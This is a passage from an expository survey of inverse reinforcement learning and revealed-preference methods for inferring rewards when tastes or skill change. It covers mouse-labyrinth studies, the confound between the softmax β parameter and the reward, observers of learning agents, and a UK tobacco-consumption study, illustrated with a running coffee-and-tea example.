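Neuroscientists who study animals have managed with hundreds of trajectories. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, analysed mice running through a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. They assumed that the reward at any moment is a mixture of a few fixed maps, each of which gives every location a reward:

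R_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} · u_k(s), with α_{k,t} = α_{k,t−1} + ε.

Here u_k is the k-th map, α_{k,t} is its weight at time t, and ε is a small random step. The weights therefore follow a *random walk*. This reflects the belief that thirst and fatigue change little in the time it takes to make one decision.

Ashwood and colleagues recovered two reward maps from 200 trajectories of thirsty mice, one centred on the water and one on the entrance. During a run, the weight on the water map fell and the weight on the entrance map rose, until the entrance became more rewarding than the water after about six seconds. The model predicted held-out trajectories much better than methods with a fixed reward did.

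No one can observe the same six seconds of a mouse's behavior 200 times, so Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering program to find similar-looking runs from different animals and different times of the night. They assumed that the weights changed in the same way over time in all of these runs. If one mouse turned back because it had drunk enough and another because it was tired, the model gives both the same history of rewards.

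Their planner also differs from the one in the lemma. It values each action as if the current reward would last, so the mouse never foresees that it will stop being thirsty. Shehab and colleagues instead assume an agent that knows all its later rewards in advance. Both planners are softmax, but the same run through the maze can imply different rewards under each.

Shehab and colleagues' second method keeps the maps but drops the random walk. They write the grid agent's reward at each step as a column of 125 numbers, so 50 steps form a matrix. If every column is a mixture of the same two maps, the matrix has rank 2, and 350 numbers describe it: 125 for each map and two weights for each step. The method looks for a low-rank reward matrix that fits the policy, so the reward can change at every step, but only in a few directions. Minimising rank is computationally hard, so they minimise the sum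 of the matrix's singular values, a common substitute.

They tested this second method by learning a reward on the open grid and using it to predict behaviour on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky cells that hold the agent in place with probability 0.8. The table gives the log-likelihood of the behaviour that the true reward produces, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Prediction based on | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
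|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward (Shehab and colleagues) | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Random-walk reward (Ashwood and colleagues) | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old behaviour, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one on both grids. On the grid with barriers, assuming that the agent would go on as before gave better predictions than either rival method, so using a badly inferred reward can be worse than using none. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the random-walk method received far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle more, but had the advantage of assuming the kind of drift that generated the weights. The agent was softmax by construction, so the test is weak evidence about people, whose planner is unknown.

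### Mice that switch between goals

Researchers disagree about whether an animal's rewards drift gradually or change in steps. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) replaced the random walk with a few separate rewards that the mouse switches between. Their model predicted the labyrinth data better, and they concluded that a mouse's goals probably change in steps. But in their simulated tests, the new method beat the random-walk method even when each could use only one reward, so some of its advantage may come from the fitting procedure instead.

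Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) study the same labyrinth in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. A small neural network keeps a running summary of what the mouse has done and uses it to estimate which reward is active at each step. From 238 trajectories of ten thirsty mice, they recovered three rewards, for finding water, going home and exploring. Their method's log-likelihood on held-out behaviour was −0.65, against −0.73 for the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), which also uses the animal's history.

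The study assumes that the mouse has a small, fixed set of rewards, that the observer knows where each action leads, and that the mouse is a softmax planner with β = 1. It also penalises rapid switching between rewards. The data did not determine the number of rewards, because predictions kept improving up to six, the largest number tried. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the labyrinth has two obvious goals, water and home, which left one reward for exploration. This choice is sensible, but it relies on prior knowledge about thirsty mice.

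### When a change in β looks like a change in taste

None of these animal studies estimates β separately. Ashwood and colleagues explain that their model doesn't need β because the size of the reward weights has the same effect. Larger weights make the mouse's choices more consistent, as a larger β would. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) also omits β from its model of animal behaviour, which recovers a separate reward for each of nine tasks in a simulated grid.

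For a choice between two drinks, the softmax formula gives

P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more coffee is worth than tea. The probability depends only on the product βd. Suppose Nora chooses coffee after 73 per cent of bad nights in January and 88 per cent in February. The product has then doubled from 1 to 2, and several histories fit:

| | β in February | d in February |
|---|---|---|
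| She likes coffee twice as much | 1 | 2 |
| She chooses twice as consistently | 2 | 1 |
| She likes coffee half as much but is four times as consistent | 4 | 0.5 |

An observer who has fixed β at 1 always reports the first history. The same happens in the other direction. If Nora is exhausted in March and her β drops to 0.5 while d is still 1, she chooses coffee 62 per cent of the time, and the observer concludes that her liking for it has halved.

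The problem remains if β can differ from day to day. The lemma still holds with log π_t divided by β_t, and any positive β_t gives a reward that fits. Data from a second environment don't remove the problem either, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the choices the same in every environment.

An unknown β is harmless while it stays constant, since it only sets the units in which the observer measures rewards. When it changes, the units change too, and the observer mistakes this for a change in Nora's rewards. If every inferred reward doubles, her best choice is still the same, so an AI system that serves her might make no mistakes. But suppose she has become more careful only about drinks, and a kitchen machine weighs her coffee against her sleep, which it values at 1.5 on the same scale. The machine would have protected her sleep in January but would serve the coffee in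 February, although what she wants has not changed.

The randomness in a softmax planner may not come from mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that two readings of it are statistically indistinguishable. Economists usually attribute the randomness to unobserved, passing changes in what a person wants, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that the agent values some variety in its choices. The two models coincide when both noise scales are set to 1, as is conventional. On the economists' reading, when Nora takes tea after a bad night, she wants tea that morning, so a machine that always brought her coffee would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

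### Evidence about errors from outside

To tell a change in β from a change in taste, an observer needs choices where the right answer is known independently. Zhu and colleagues had such choices in another experiment, where thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The researchers moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was choosing correctly most of the time. The fitted model divided the behaviour into three rewards. Under "exploitation", the mice stayed with a spout that had given water and left one that had not, and they were right 86 per cent of the time. Under "disengaged", they still tended to stay after a success but chose almost at random after a failure, and were right 64 per cent of the time. The third reward, "exploration", made them switch spouts whether or not the last one had given water.

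The model represents a disengaged mouse as wanting something else, but a thirsty mouse probably still wants water and may only be choosing badly for a while. This second explanation can be investigated because the researchers knew which spout had the water and could measure how often the mice chose wrongly. Investigating it still requires assuming that a mouse deprived of water keeps wanting it, which few people would dispute.

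A similar test for Nora might mix in choices between two sums of money that differ so little that she sometimes picks the smaller one by accident. If she takes the larger sum 73 per cent of the time in January and 88 per cent in February, her β has probably doubled, and her coffee drinking is no evidence that her tastes have changed. If the figure stays at 73 per cent, a change of taste is the better explanation. This works only if the extra money is worth the same to her in both months and the same β applies to her choices about money and drinks. These are normative assumptions too, but narrower than fixing β for all her behaviour.

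Such measurements can be useful even if they never perfectly describe how people err. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study in which a wrong model of the planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. They also report that an attempt to learn the planner before the reward ran into serious practical difficulties.

Researchers could use brain recordings to check the rewards instead of the errors. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards inferred from the spontaneous behaviour of mice correlated modestly, at about 0.3, with dopamine levels measured at the same time. A correlation does not depend on the units of the reward, so it cannot determine β by itself. But if the inferred rewards doubled from one month to the next while dopamine swings stayed the same size, a change in β would become a more likely explanation than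 a change in the rewards.

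## Assuming the reward is fixed and the person is learning

The opposite assumption is that Nora's wants never change and she only gets better at satisfying them. On this view, if she switches from tea to coffee, she preferred coffee all along and has only now found this out or learned to make it properly. Shehab and colleagues explain changes in behaviour by changes in reward, whereas here every change comes from the planner. If the planner can change in any way, every reward fits her behaviour, so the observer has to assume something about how people learn.

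A well-known version of this view in economics is Stigler and Becker's (1977) *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. For example, people who hear more good music tend to want more of it, which Alfred Marshall had attributed to a change in taste. Stigler and Becker argue instead that listening builds a skill, so an hour of music produces more appreciation than before. Because appreciation then takes less time, people consume more of it, although they value it exactly as they always did. Stigler and Becker also explain heroin use with fixed tastes. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so users who are unwilling to go without euphoria take more heroin while getting less euphoria.

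They admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. That is a fair test for predicting concert attendance, but it doesn't tell an AI system whether Nora's tea drinking last year was a mistake. Other theorists let more than skill and information change. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares a model in which only a person's information changes, one in which prior beliefs change too, and one in which even fundamental desires can change. *A model of non-informational preference change* argues that learning can't account for changes that come from experience or psychology. In its model, only some features of the options matter to a person, and preferences change when different features start to matter. For example, Nora might begin to care about caffeine without learning anything new about either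 drink.

### Two models of a learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn the learning view into a mathematical problem. A learner with a fixed reward R* chooses an action each day and sees the reward it brings. The observer sees only the actions and has to estimate R* every day.

Their first learner is *no-regret*. Regret here is what the learner loses by not taking the best action from the start:

Regret = T · max_a R*(a) − Σ_t R*(a_t).

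A learner is no-regret if this total stays below some bound f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per day goes to zero. If f(T) = √T, Nora can lose up to 10 in the first 100 days and up to 100 in the first 10,000, so the limit on her average daily loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The definition doesn't specify how she learns.

Their second learner is a softmax planner with a fixed β who does not know her own reward and acts on an estimate of it, R̂_t. The estimate has to converge to her true reward. Its largest error in any entry each day, summed over T days, may grow no faster than T^α for some α below 1.

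Neither learner is a special case of the other. Suppose Nora is a softmax learner with β = 1, and coffee is worth 1 more to her than tea. Even after she has learned everything, she drinks tea on 27 per cent of mornings, so her regret grows by 0.27 a day forever.

### What the observer can recover

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways:

- *Best action.* How much would Nora lose if someone gave her the drink that looks best under the estimated reward?
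- *Choice probabilities.* How far are the softmax probabilities under the estimated reward from those under the true one? They measure this with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
- *Full reward.* How large is the biggest error in any single entry of the reward?

In each case they add up the errors over T days. The observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than T.

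| What the observer has to get right | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| Choice probabilities | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Full reward | Impossible | Possible |

The pattern is the same with one state or many, but with many states the observer estimates each action's value including its later consequences. The main conjecture is that the total error in the choice probabilities grows no faster than β√(|A|T) for a softmax learner with one state. With more states, the conjectured bound also contains a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Proving these bounds would also settle the best-action row, because an observer who gets the choice probabilities nearly right also gets the best action nearly right.

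### Copying yesterday's drink

For a no-regret learner, the observer can find the best action with a simple method. The observer guesses on the first day. On every later day, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for whatever Nora drank the day before and 0 for everything else, which is the copied reward delayed by one day.

The drink that looks best under this prediction is always yesterday's drink. The observer's loss on day t is therefore Nora's own loss on day t − 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess costs at most 1, and the losses after that add up to no more than Nora's regret:

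total error ≤ 1 + f(T).

Suppose coffee is worth 0.9 to Nora and tea 0.4, and she drinks tea, coffee, tea, coffee, coffee. Each tea is worth 0.5 less to her than a coffee, so her regret is 1. An observer who first guesses tea and then copies her previous choice would serve tea, tea, coffee, tea, coffee, for a regret of 1.5. With several states, the observer has to guess once in each state before seeing her choose there, and the bound becomes |S| + f(T).

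So a reward that contains no information about what Nora wants is good enough for a machine that only has to imitate her best action. The proof works because it assumes that Nora ends up choosing well.

### Why the rest of the reward stays hidden

The method fails if the machine has to learn more than Nora's favourite. Suppose she drinks tea every morning from the first day. This behaviour has zero regret if tea is worth 1 and coffee 0. It also has zero regret if both are worth 0.5, because then no choice could have been better. The machine therefore can't determine from her behaviour whether she wants only tea or is indifferent between the two.

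An observer who sees nothing but tea has to make the same predictions in both cases. The two rewards differ by 0.5 in each entry, so no estimate can be closer than 0.25 to both of them. The best compromise, 0.75 for tea and 0.25 for coffee, is off by 0.25 whichever reward is true. In the worse case, the total error therefore grows linearly, to at least 25 after 100 days and 250 after 1,000. The observer can't reliably infer the choice probabilities either, because with β = 1 a softmax planner would drink tea 73 per cent of the time under the first reward and 50 per cent under the second.

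Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that observing a no-regret learner reveals the preferred action in each state and, in general, nothing else. They note that this may be of little practical use, since people often want a reward that still works when the environment changes. For example, if the tea runs out and the machine has to choose between coffee and cocoa, years of watching the person drink tea don't show which of the two they prefer.

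### A constant reward fits every record

The assumption is even weaker than these results suggest. Give every action the same reward c. The best fixed action earns T · c, and so does any other sequence of actions, so

Regret = T · c − T · c = 0.

If Nora values tea and coffee equally, she has no regret whether she drinks tea for a year, switches to coffee, or tosses a coin each morning. The no-regret assumption alone therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour. To test it, an observer must also assume that Nora cares which drink she gets, and by how much. If the difference in reward is at least 0.2, for instance, drinking each half of the time gives her an average regret of at least 0.1 a day, so she is not a no-regret learner.

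*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, the analyst declares how far from optimal the behaviour may be, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every declaration. A constant reward always does. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues add a much worse baseline and choose the remaining reward that best separates the demonstrators from it. They tested this on a language model that had to solve arithmetic problems with five tools, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The learned reward preferred a perfect answer to a nearly perfect one 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a constant reward and 32 per cent for a standard method that treats demonstrators as softmax planners. The baseline helps, but the analyst must already know or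 assume that it is much worse than the demonstrators.

In advertising auctions, money provides such knowledge. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) infers what a click is worth to advertisers without assuming any particular learning method. The analyst doesn't know how low the advertisers' regret is, so the result is a *rationalizable set*, which contains every pair of value and regret that fits the bids. Suppose an advertiser's varying bids brought 10 clicks a day for $20. A constant low bid would have brought 6 clicks for $4, and a constant high bid 12 clicks for $25. If a click is worth $3.50, the advertiser made $15 a day and could have made $17 with either constant bid, so the regret is $2. No other value gives a regret that low. If we allow a regret of up to $4, any value from $3 to $4.50 fits.

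One way to get a single answer is to pick the value with the least regret, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls reasonable. This rule adds an assumption, and for Nora it would always select indifference, because a constant reward has no regret. The auction method avoids this problem because the analyst knows what advertisers paid and assumes that a dollar is always worth a dollar to them. In a study Hartline cites, the auction method predicted behaviour under changed conditions, such as a change in supply, better than classical econometric methods.

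### Estimating a softmax learner's reward

A softmax learner never stops trying the worse options, so the observer can tell how much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an *averaging strategy*, which takes the share of days on which the learner has chosen each action so far and finds the reward that would produce those shares under a softmax planner. With two drinks, the estimated advantage of tea is

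(1/β) · log(share of tea / share of coffee).

They prove that the total error in the full reward grows more slowly than T under four conditions:

- The observer knows β, and β never changes.
- The observer knows what the rewards add up to, since adding the same amount to all of them would not change any choice.
- The learner's own estimate converges to the true reward, as the definition requires.
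- The errors count only from the day by which the learner has tried every action.

With probability 1 − ε, the error on each such day t is at most

(2 / βκ_t) · √(2 log(2|A|(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1) / (κ_t (t − 1)),

where κ_t is the smallest share or true probability of any action. The first term is the observer's sampling error and the second is the learner's own error, averaged over the days so far. Both shrink as the record gets longer.

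The guarantee is loose for a record no longer than a human life. If coffee is worth 1 more than tea and β = 1, κ_t is about 0.27. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee's first term alone is about 1.1 after 1,000 days, which is larger than the true difference of 1, and it takes about 180,000 days to fall to 0.1. The actual error would usually be far smaller. If Nora had finished learning, chance would typically move the estimated difference by about 0.07 after 1,000 days.

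The bound also leaves less of the conjectures to prove. If every entry of the estimated reward is within δ of the truth, then the drink that looks best is at most 2δ worse than the best one, and the KL divergence is at most 2βδ. With one state, errors in the best action and the choice probabilities therefore also grow more slowly than T once the learner has tried everything. It is still unknown whether these errors satisfy the sharper conjectured bound, which doesn't get worse when some action is very rare.

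### When the reward really did change

Now suppose that Nora's tastes change after all. She is a softmax planner with β = 1 who knows exactly what she wants. For 500 days she drinks tea on 90 per cent of mornings, because tea is worth 2.2 more to her than coffee. Then her preference reverses, and for the next 500 days she drinks tea on only 10 per cent of mornings. The averaging strategy gives these estimates if she then keeps her new preference:

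| Day | Share of tea so far | Estimated advantage of tea | True advantage of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 600 | 77% | 1.2 | −2.2 |
| 750 | 63% | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0 | −2.2 |
| 2,000 | 30% | −0.8 | −2.2 |

On day 1,000 the observer concludes that Nora is indifferent, which was never true. A kitchen machine that relied on this estimate would have kept serving tea for nearly 500 days after she stopped preferring it. Copying yesterday's drink is a cruder method, but it adapts almost at once and serves coffee on about 90 per cent of mornings after the change. If we judge each day by that day's reward, the reversal adds at most 2.2 to this method's total error, which is the reward lost by serving one wrong drink.

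This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed reward. An observer who looks at the order of the choices would also see that something is wrong. If Nora were indifferent throughout, she would drink tea on about 250 of the first 500 mornings, give or take 11, but she drank it on 450. Describing her choices takes about 1,000 bits using one share of tea for the whole record, but about 480 using a separate share for each half, including roughly 10 for the date of the change. The data therefore leave almost no doubt that her behaviour changed.

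They don't show that her reward changed. Someone who believes in fixed tastes can say that Nora always preferred coffee by 2.2 and spent the first 500 days finding out. If her estimate was the exact reverse of the truth, each entry was off by 2.2 a day, for a total error of about 1,100, and she made no errors after that. The definition of a softmax learner limits how fast the total error may grow but not how large it may be at the start, and f(T) = 50√T would allow all of it. Since the constant, here 50, can be any size, no finite record can refute the claim that she was learning.

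Several arguments count against this explanation. Nora drank coffee on about 50 of those first 500 mornings, and someone who preferred it should have noticed. People who are learning also tend to start erratically and then settle, but she was as consistent before the change as after it. If she went back to tea on day 1,001, the defender would have to explain why she had unlearned something. But each of these arguments relies on a view of how people learn, and the defender can hold a different one. For example, Nora may have needed 50 cups to develop the skill of enjoying coffee, just as Stigler and Becker's listeners had to develop the skill of enjoying music.

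What a machine should have served Nora on day 300 depends on which account is right. If her tastes later changed, it should have served tea. If she was wrong about coffee, it should have served coffee, even though she would usually have refused it. If she had yet to acquire the taste, an occasional coffee might have been worth serving to help her acquire it.

### Specifying how the person learns

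The observer can make the learning account testable by assuming a particular learning rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer looks for one fixed reward that explains every update of the learner's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* assumes that the agent's learning rate is small and known to the observer. If no fixed reward explains the changes under the assumed rule, either the reward changed or the rule is wrong.

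Knowing the learner's rule can also reveal much more about the reward than assuming only that the learner has no regret. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies learners who choose repeatedly between options with random payoffs. One learner tries options at random for a while and then commits to the one with the best average. This is a no-regret method, but the learner's choices never show how much worse the rejected options are. Another learner drops an option once its average trails the leader's by a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. An option that lasts 400 trials instead of 100 is therefore only about half as far behind. Guo and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the rule can recover the sizes of the rewards from a single record of choices, which matters because a person's life provides only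 one. The proof assumes that the reward is fixed and that the learner follows the rule exactly.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a learner can reveal more about their preferences than someone who has finished learning. In their simplest example, one action usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but chance sometimes swaps the fruit. If the fruit is swapped half of the time, the choice makes no difference, and an observer learns nothing from the actions of someone who knows this. A learner who gets an apple and then repeats the same action shows that they like apples. The observer has to assume that the learner repeats what worked, because a learner who repeated what failed would behave the same way if they preferred bananas.

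Giles and Chan also tested what happens when the observer is wrong about whether the person is learning. In a simulated grid with 25 possible rewards, each reward started with a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 runs, an observer who mistook a learner for a settled agent, or a settled agent for a learner, gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. In one test, the probability of the true reward still reached at least 20 per cent over most of the range of wrong settings. Both kinds of agent had fixed rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well an observer would do with someone whose tastes had changed.

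## Allowing tastes to change for one good only

Economists have proved a result close to the extended theorem under much stricter assumptions. They assume that a shopper always buys the best bundle of goods within their budget, so the planner is known and makes no mistakes, and that the shopper's tastes can change for only one good. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, proved that changing tastes can explain any finite record of purchases in which the shopper buys a different amount of that good each time.

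### When purchases contradict stable tastes

The result belongs to the theory of revealed preference, which also supplies the test for contradictory purchases that Crawford and Pless used. If Nora could have afforded a bundle she did not buy, she must like her own purchase at least as much, and strictly more if the other bundle was cheaper. These comparisons form chains, and the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that the chains never contradict each other. If they rank bundle A at least as high as bundle B, Nora must never buy B when A would have cost less. According to Afriat's theorem, which Blundell sets out in the lecture *Consumer Behaviour and Revealed Preference* (2017), a record satisfies GARP exactly when some stable and well-behaved utility function explains all of it. The utility function plays the role of the reward function here.

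Suppose Nora buys packets of coffee and tea in two weeks, and the prices swap in between:

| | Price of coffee, tea | Packets of coffee, tea | What she paid | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Week 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 5 | 4 |

Each week she turned down the other week's bundle although it was cheaper, so no stable utility function explains both purchases.

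### Treating a change of taste as a change of price

Adams and colleagues split utility into a stable part and a part that changes:

u_t(q) = v(q) + α_t · q₁

Here q is the whole bundle, v is the stable *base utility*, and q₁ is the amount of the one good for which tastes may change. The number α_t is the change in the value of each extra unit of that good in period t. If the good is coffee, a higher α_t raises the value of every packet by the same amount and does not change Nora's trade-offs between the other goods.

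When Nora has bought the best bundle she can afford, one more packet of coffee is worth exactly as much to her as the money it costs. Let λ_t be the utility of one more unit of money and p_t the price of coffee. Then

marginal base utility of coffee = λ_t p_t − α_t = λ_t (p_t − α_t/λ_t).

The last bracketed expression is the *virtual price*. Nora buys what someone with unchanged tastes would buy at this price, given a suitably adjusted budget. The fraction α_t/λ_t is the change in her willingness to pay. If coffee costs 3 and her willingness to pay has fallen by 1, she acts as if it cost 4. Adams and colleagues therefore compare a campaign that puts people off a product to a tax on it.

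Their Theorem 1 gives the exact conditions under which such shifts explain a record. For each period there must be a base utility v_t of the purchase, a positive λ_t and a shift α_t, such that for every two periods s and t

v_s − v_t + α_t (q_s1 − q_t1) ≤ λ_t · (extra cost of purchase s at the prices of period t).

This means that by her tastes in period t, switching to what she bought in period s would gain her no more utility than the extra money is worth. The virtual price also cannot be negative. If all the shifts are zero, these are Afriat's conditions for stable tastes.

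Suppose Nora's willingness to pay for coffee rises by w in week 2, so that the virtual price of coffee is 2 − w. At that price, her week 2 purchase costs 2(2 − w) + 1 = 5 − 2w, and her week 1 purchase would cost (2 − w) + 2 = 4 − w. The contradiction disappears when w is greater than 1, because the week 1 purchase then costs more than the week 2 purchase and she could not have afforded it. If w is exactly 1, both purchases cost 3 and the contradiction remains. The virtual price cannot be negative, so w can be at most 2.

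A fall of more than 1 in her willingness to pay for tea in week 2 would explain her purchases as well as a growing taste for coffee does. A single mistake in either week would also explain them. If her tastes never changed and the mistake was in week 2, she paid 5 when a bundle she liked better cost 4. That gives her a score of 0.8 on the efficiency measure that Crawford and Pless applied to Danish households.

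### Why one good is enough

If willingness to pay could change for every good in every period, the model would have as many free parameters as observations, so it would unsurprisingly fit any data. By Theorem 2, shifts for one good are enough to fit any data, provided that the shopper buys a different amount of that good in every period.

The proof adapts a theorem from Varian's *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (1988), which covers the case where we know everything shoppers bought but not the price they paid for one good. If we assume a high enough price for that good, here coffee, in every period, then any purchase with more coffee costs more than any purchase with less, whatever else they contain. In each period, Nora could therefore have afforded the recorded purchases with less coffee than her own, but none of those with more. Each choice ranks her purchase only above purchases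 with less coffee, so the rankings can never form a contradictory loop.

The virtual price in period t is high enough if, for every other period s, it exceeds

(cost of the other goods in purchase s − cost of the other goods in purchase t) / (q_t1 − q_s1),

with both costs at the prices of period t. In the example, the virtual price of coffee has to be above 2 in week 1 and above 1 in week 2. It already costs 2 in week 2, so only the first price has to rise, from 1 to more than 2. This means that Nora's willingness to pay was more than 1 lower in week 1, which is the same change as before, measured from the other week.

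The proof therefore explains any record with a base utility that ranks purchases only by how much coffee they include, plus a strong enough dislike of coffee whenever Nora bought little of it. Like the copied reward, this explanation comes mechanically from the record, and an observer learns nothing from it about what she wants.

Some records remain unexplained. If Nora buys the same amount of coffee in several periods, a changing taste for coffee cannot explain contradictions among her other purchases in those periods. For example, if she buys no coffee in March or April, and her purchases of tea and cocoa in those two months contradict each other, the observer needs another explanation.

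Varian called the theorem on unknown prices a negative result, but also showed how to recover some testable content by limiting how much the shopper could have spent on the good. Varian's example has the same numbers as Nora's two weeks, plus a third good of unknown price. The contradiction disappears only if the shopper spent more than 1 on the third good in the first period, so anyone who knows that the shopper spent less than that can reject the third good as an explanation. Similarly, an observer who is sure that nobody's willingness to pay for coffee changes by more than 1 in a week can conclude that a changed taste for coffee does not explain Nora's purchases. That would be a normative assumption about how fast tastes change. Van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, found an error in Varian's proof of a companion theorem about unknown quantities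 and supplied a correct proof, but the error does not affect the theorem on unknown prices.

*Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior* (Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues, 2023) shows that records of many people's choices can rule out some accounts of changing preferences that one person's record cannot. Suppose three similar groups each choose between a different pair of the lotteries x, y and z. Anyone who prefers x to z must also prefer x to y or y to z. If 20 per cent choose x over y and 20 per cent choose y over z, at most 40 per cent can choose x over z, however often people change their minds. In an experiment with 2,135 people, 8 per cent made choices that no stable ranking explains, but the data as a whole were compatible with changing preferences. The approach assumes that people always choose what they currently prefer, and that the spread of preferences does not depend on which options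 people are offered. It can reject a theory about the population, but it does not show whether a particular person's tastes changed.

### The smallest taste shift

Many series of shifts fit the same record, so Adams and colleagues choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, Σ α_t², where each shift α_t is measured from the tastes of the first period. This is similar to searching for the fewest reward switches, but it minimizes the size of the changes instead of their number.

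The rule assumes that the shopper is fully rational in every period. An observer who preferred to assume stable tastes could instead explain any record with the smallest set of mistakes that fits it. Nora's record can therefore be explained either by a change in her taste for coffee or by her wasting a fifth of her budget in one week.

"Smallest" also depends on how we measure utility. To see this, set λ₁ = 1, since the method needs some fixed scale. The inequalities of Theorem 1 for Nora's two weeks are then

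v₂ − v₁ ≤ −1  and  v₁ − v₂ − α₂ ≤ −λ₂.

Adding them gives α₂ ≥ 1 + λ₂. The virtual price cannot be negative, so α₂ ≤ 2λ₂, and λ₂ must therefore be at least 1. The smallest possible shift is α₂ = 2, with λ₂ = 1. In money, this is a rise of 2 in Nora's willingness to pay, which makes the virtual price of coffee zero and is the largest rise the model allows. A rise of 1.01 would also have removed the contradiction, but the method does not select it because it requires λ₂ = 100 and α₂ = 101, a much larger shift in utility.

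The result also depends on which week's tastes we measure from. If we measure from week 2 and set λ₂ = 1, we can bring the shift in week 1 as close to 1 as we like, but only by letting λ₁ approach zero, which makes the implied change in willingness to pay grow without limit. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the size of α has no clear behavioural meaning and report willingness to pay instead, but they still choose the explanation by the size of α.

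Finally, the method attributes choices to a change in tastes only when prices cannot explain them. If a record satisfies GARP, the smallest taste shift that fits it is zero, even if the shopper's tastes did change.

### Tobacco in the United Kingdom

Adams and colleagues used the method to ask how much of the fall in British smoking between 1980 and 2000 came from rising tobacco prices and how much from changing tastes. Tobacco was a sensible choice for the one good because people were learning about its dangers. The data came from every second year of a survey that covered about 7,000 households a year. They studied people aged 25 to 35 in 1980 and divided them into those who had left school by the minimum age of 15 and those who had stayed longer.

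The survey did not follow the same people over time, so Adams and colleagues compared the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles of tobacco's share of spending within each education group, which they call light, moderate and heavy smokers. This treats the 75th percentile in 2000 as the same kind of person as the 75th percentile in 1980, and assumes that changes of taste never alter people's ranks. They also gave all groups the same base utility so that the sizes of the shifts could be compared. To make contradictions easier to detect, they estimated what each group would buy if each budget were just large enough to afford the previous purchase.

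At these budgets, tobacco's estimated share of spending on tobacco and other non-durable goods changed as follows:

| | Left school by 15: 1980 | 2000 | Stayed longer: 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

The rise in the relative price of tobacco could not explain the whole fall for any group, so some shift in taste was needed to explain the rest. Among light and moderate smokers, the shift away from tobacco was larger for people with more education. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference among heavy smokers was not. In several years, the tastes of heavy smokers with less education did not differ significantly from the 1980 starting point. Blundell summarizes the study as showing that prices largely explain the fall among less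 educated households, while changing tastes were the key factor among the more educated.

Adams and colleagues also looked at light and heavy drinkers separately. In their detailed results, education made a significant difference only for moderate smokers who drank little, but in their conclusion they report differences for every group except heavy smokers who drank heavily. In both places, they report that the tastes of this last group hardly changed.

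Surveys of health beliefs give some outside support for a change in tastes. Between 1984 and 1996, the share who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45.2 to 83.3 per cent among the more educated and from 39.8 to 72.4 per cent among the less educated. The 1984 figures are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere puts the share for the whole sample at 25.8 per cent, lower than for either group. Adams and colleagues did not formally test whether information changed tastes.

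The assumption of full rationality is hard to accept for an addictive drug. Adams and colleagues suggest that the tastes of heavy smokers were stable because nicotine addiction has a genetic basis. But many of these smokers may have wanted to stop and failed. In that case their wants changed while their purchases did not, and a method that treats every purchase as the best available choice cannot detect the change.

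### Habits and anticipation

Adams and colleagues used data from every second year partly so that smoking habits would have time to weaken, because their model assumes that what someone smoked last year doesn't affect how much they enjoy smoking now. Other economic models let today's utility depend on consumption at other times as well. Models of *habit formation* include past consumption, and models of *anticipation* include future consumption. Both keep the utility function itself fixed.

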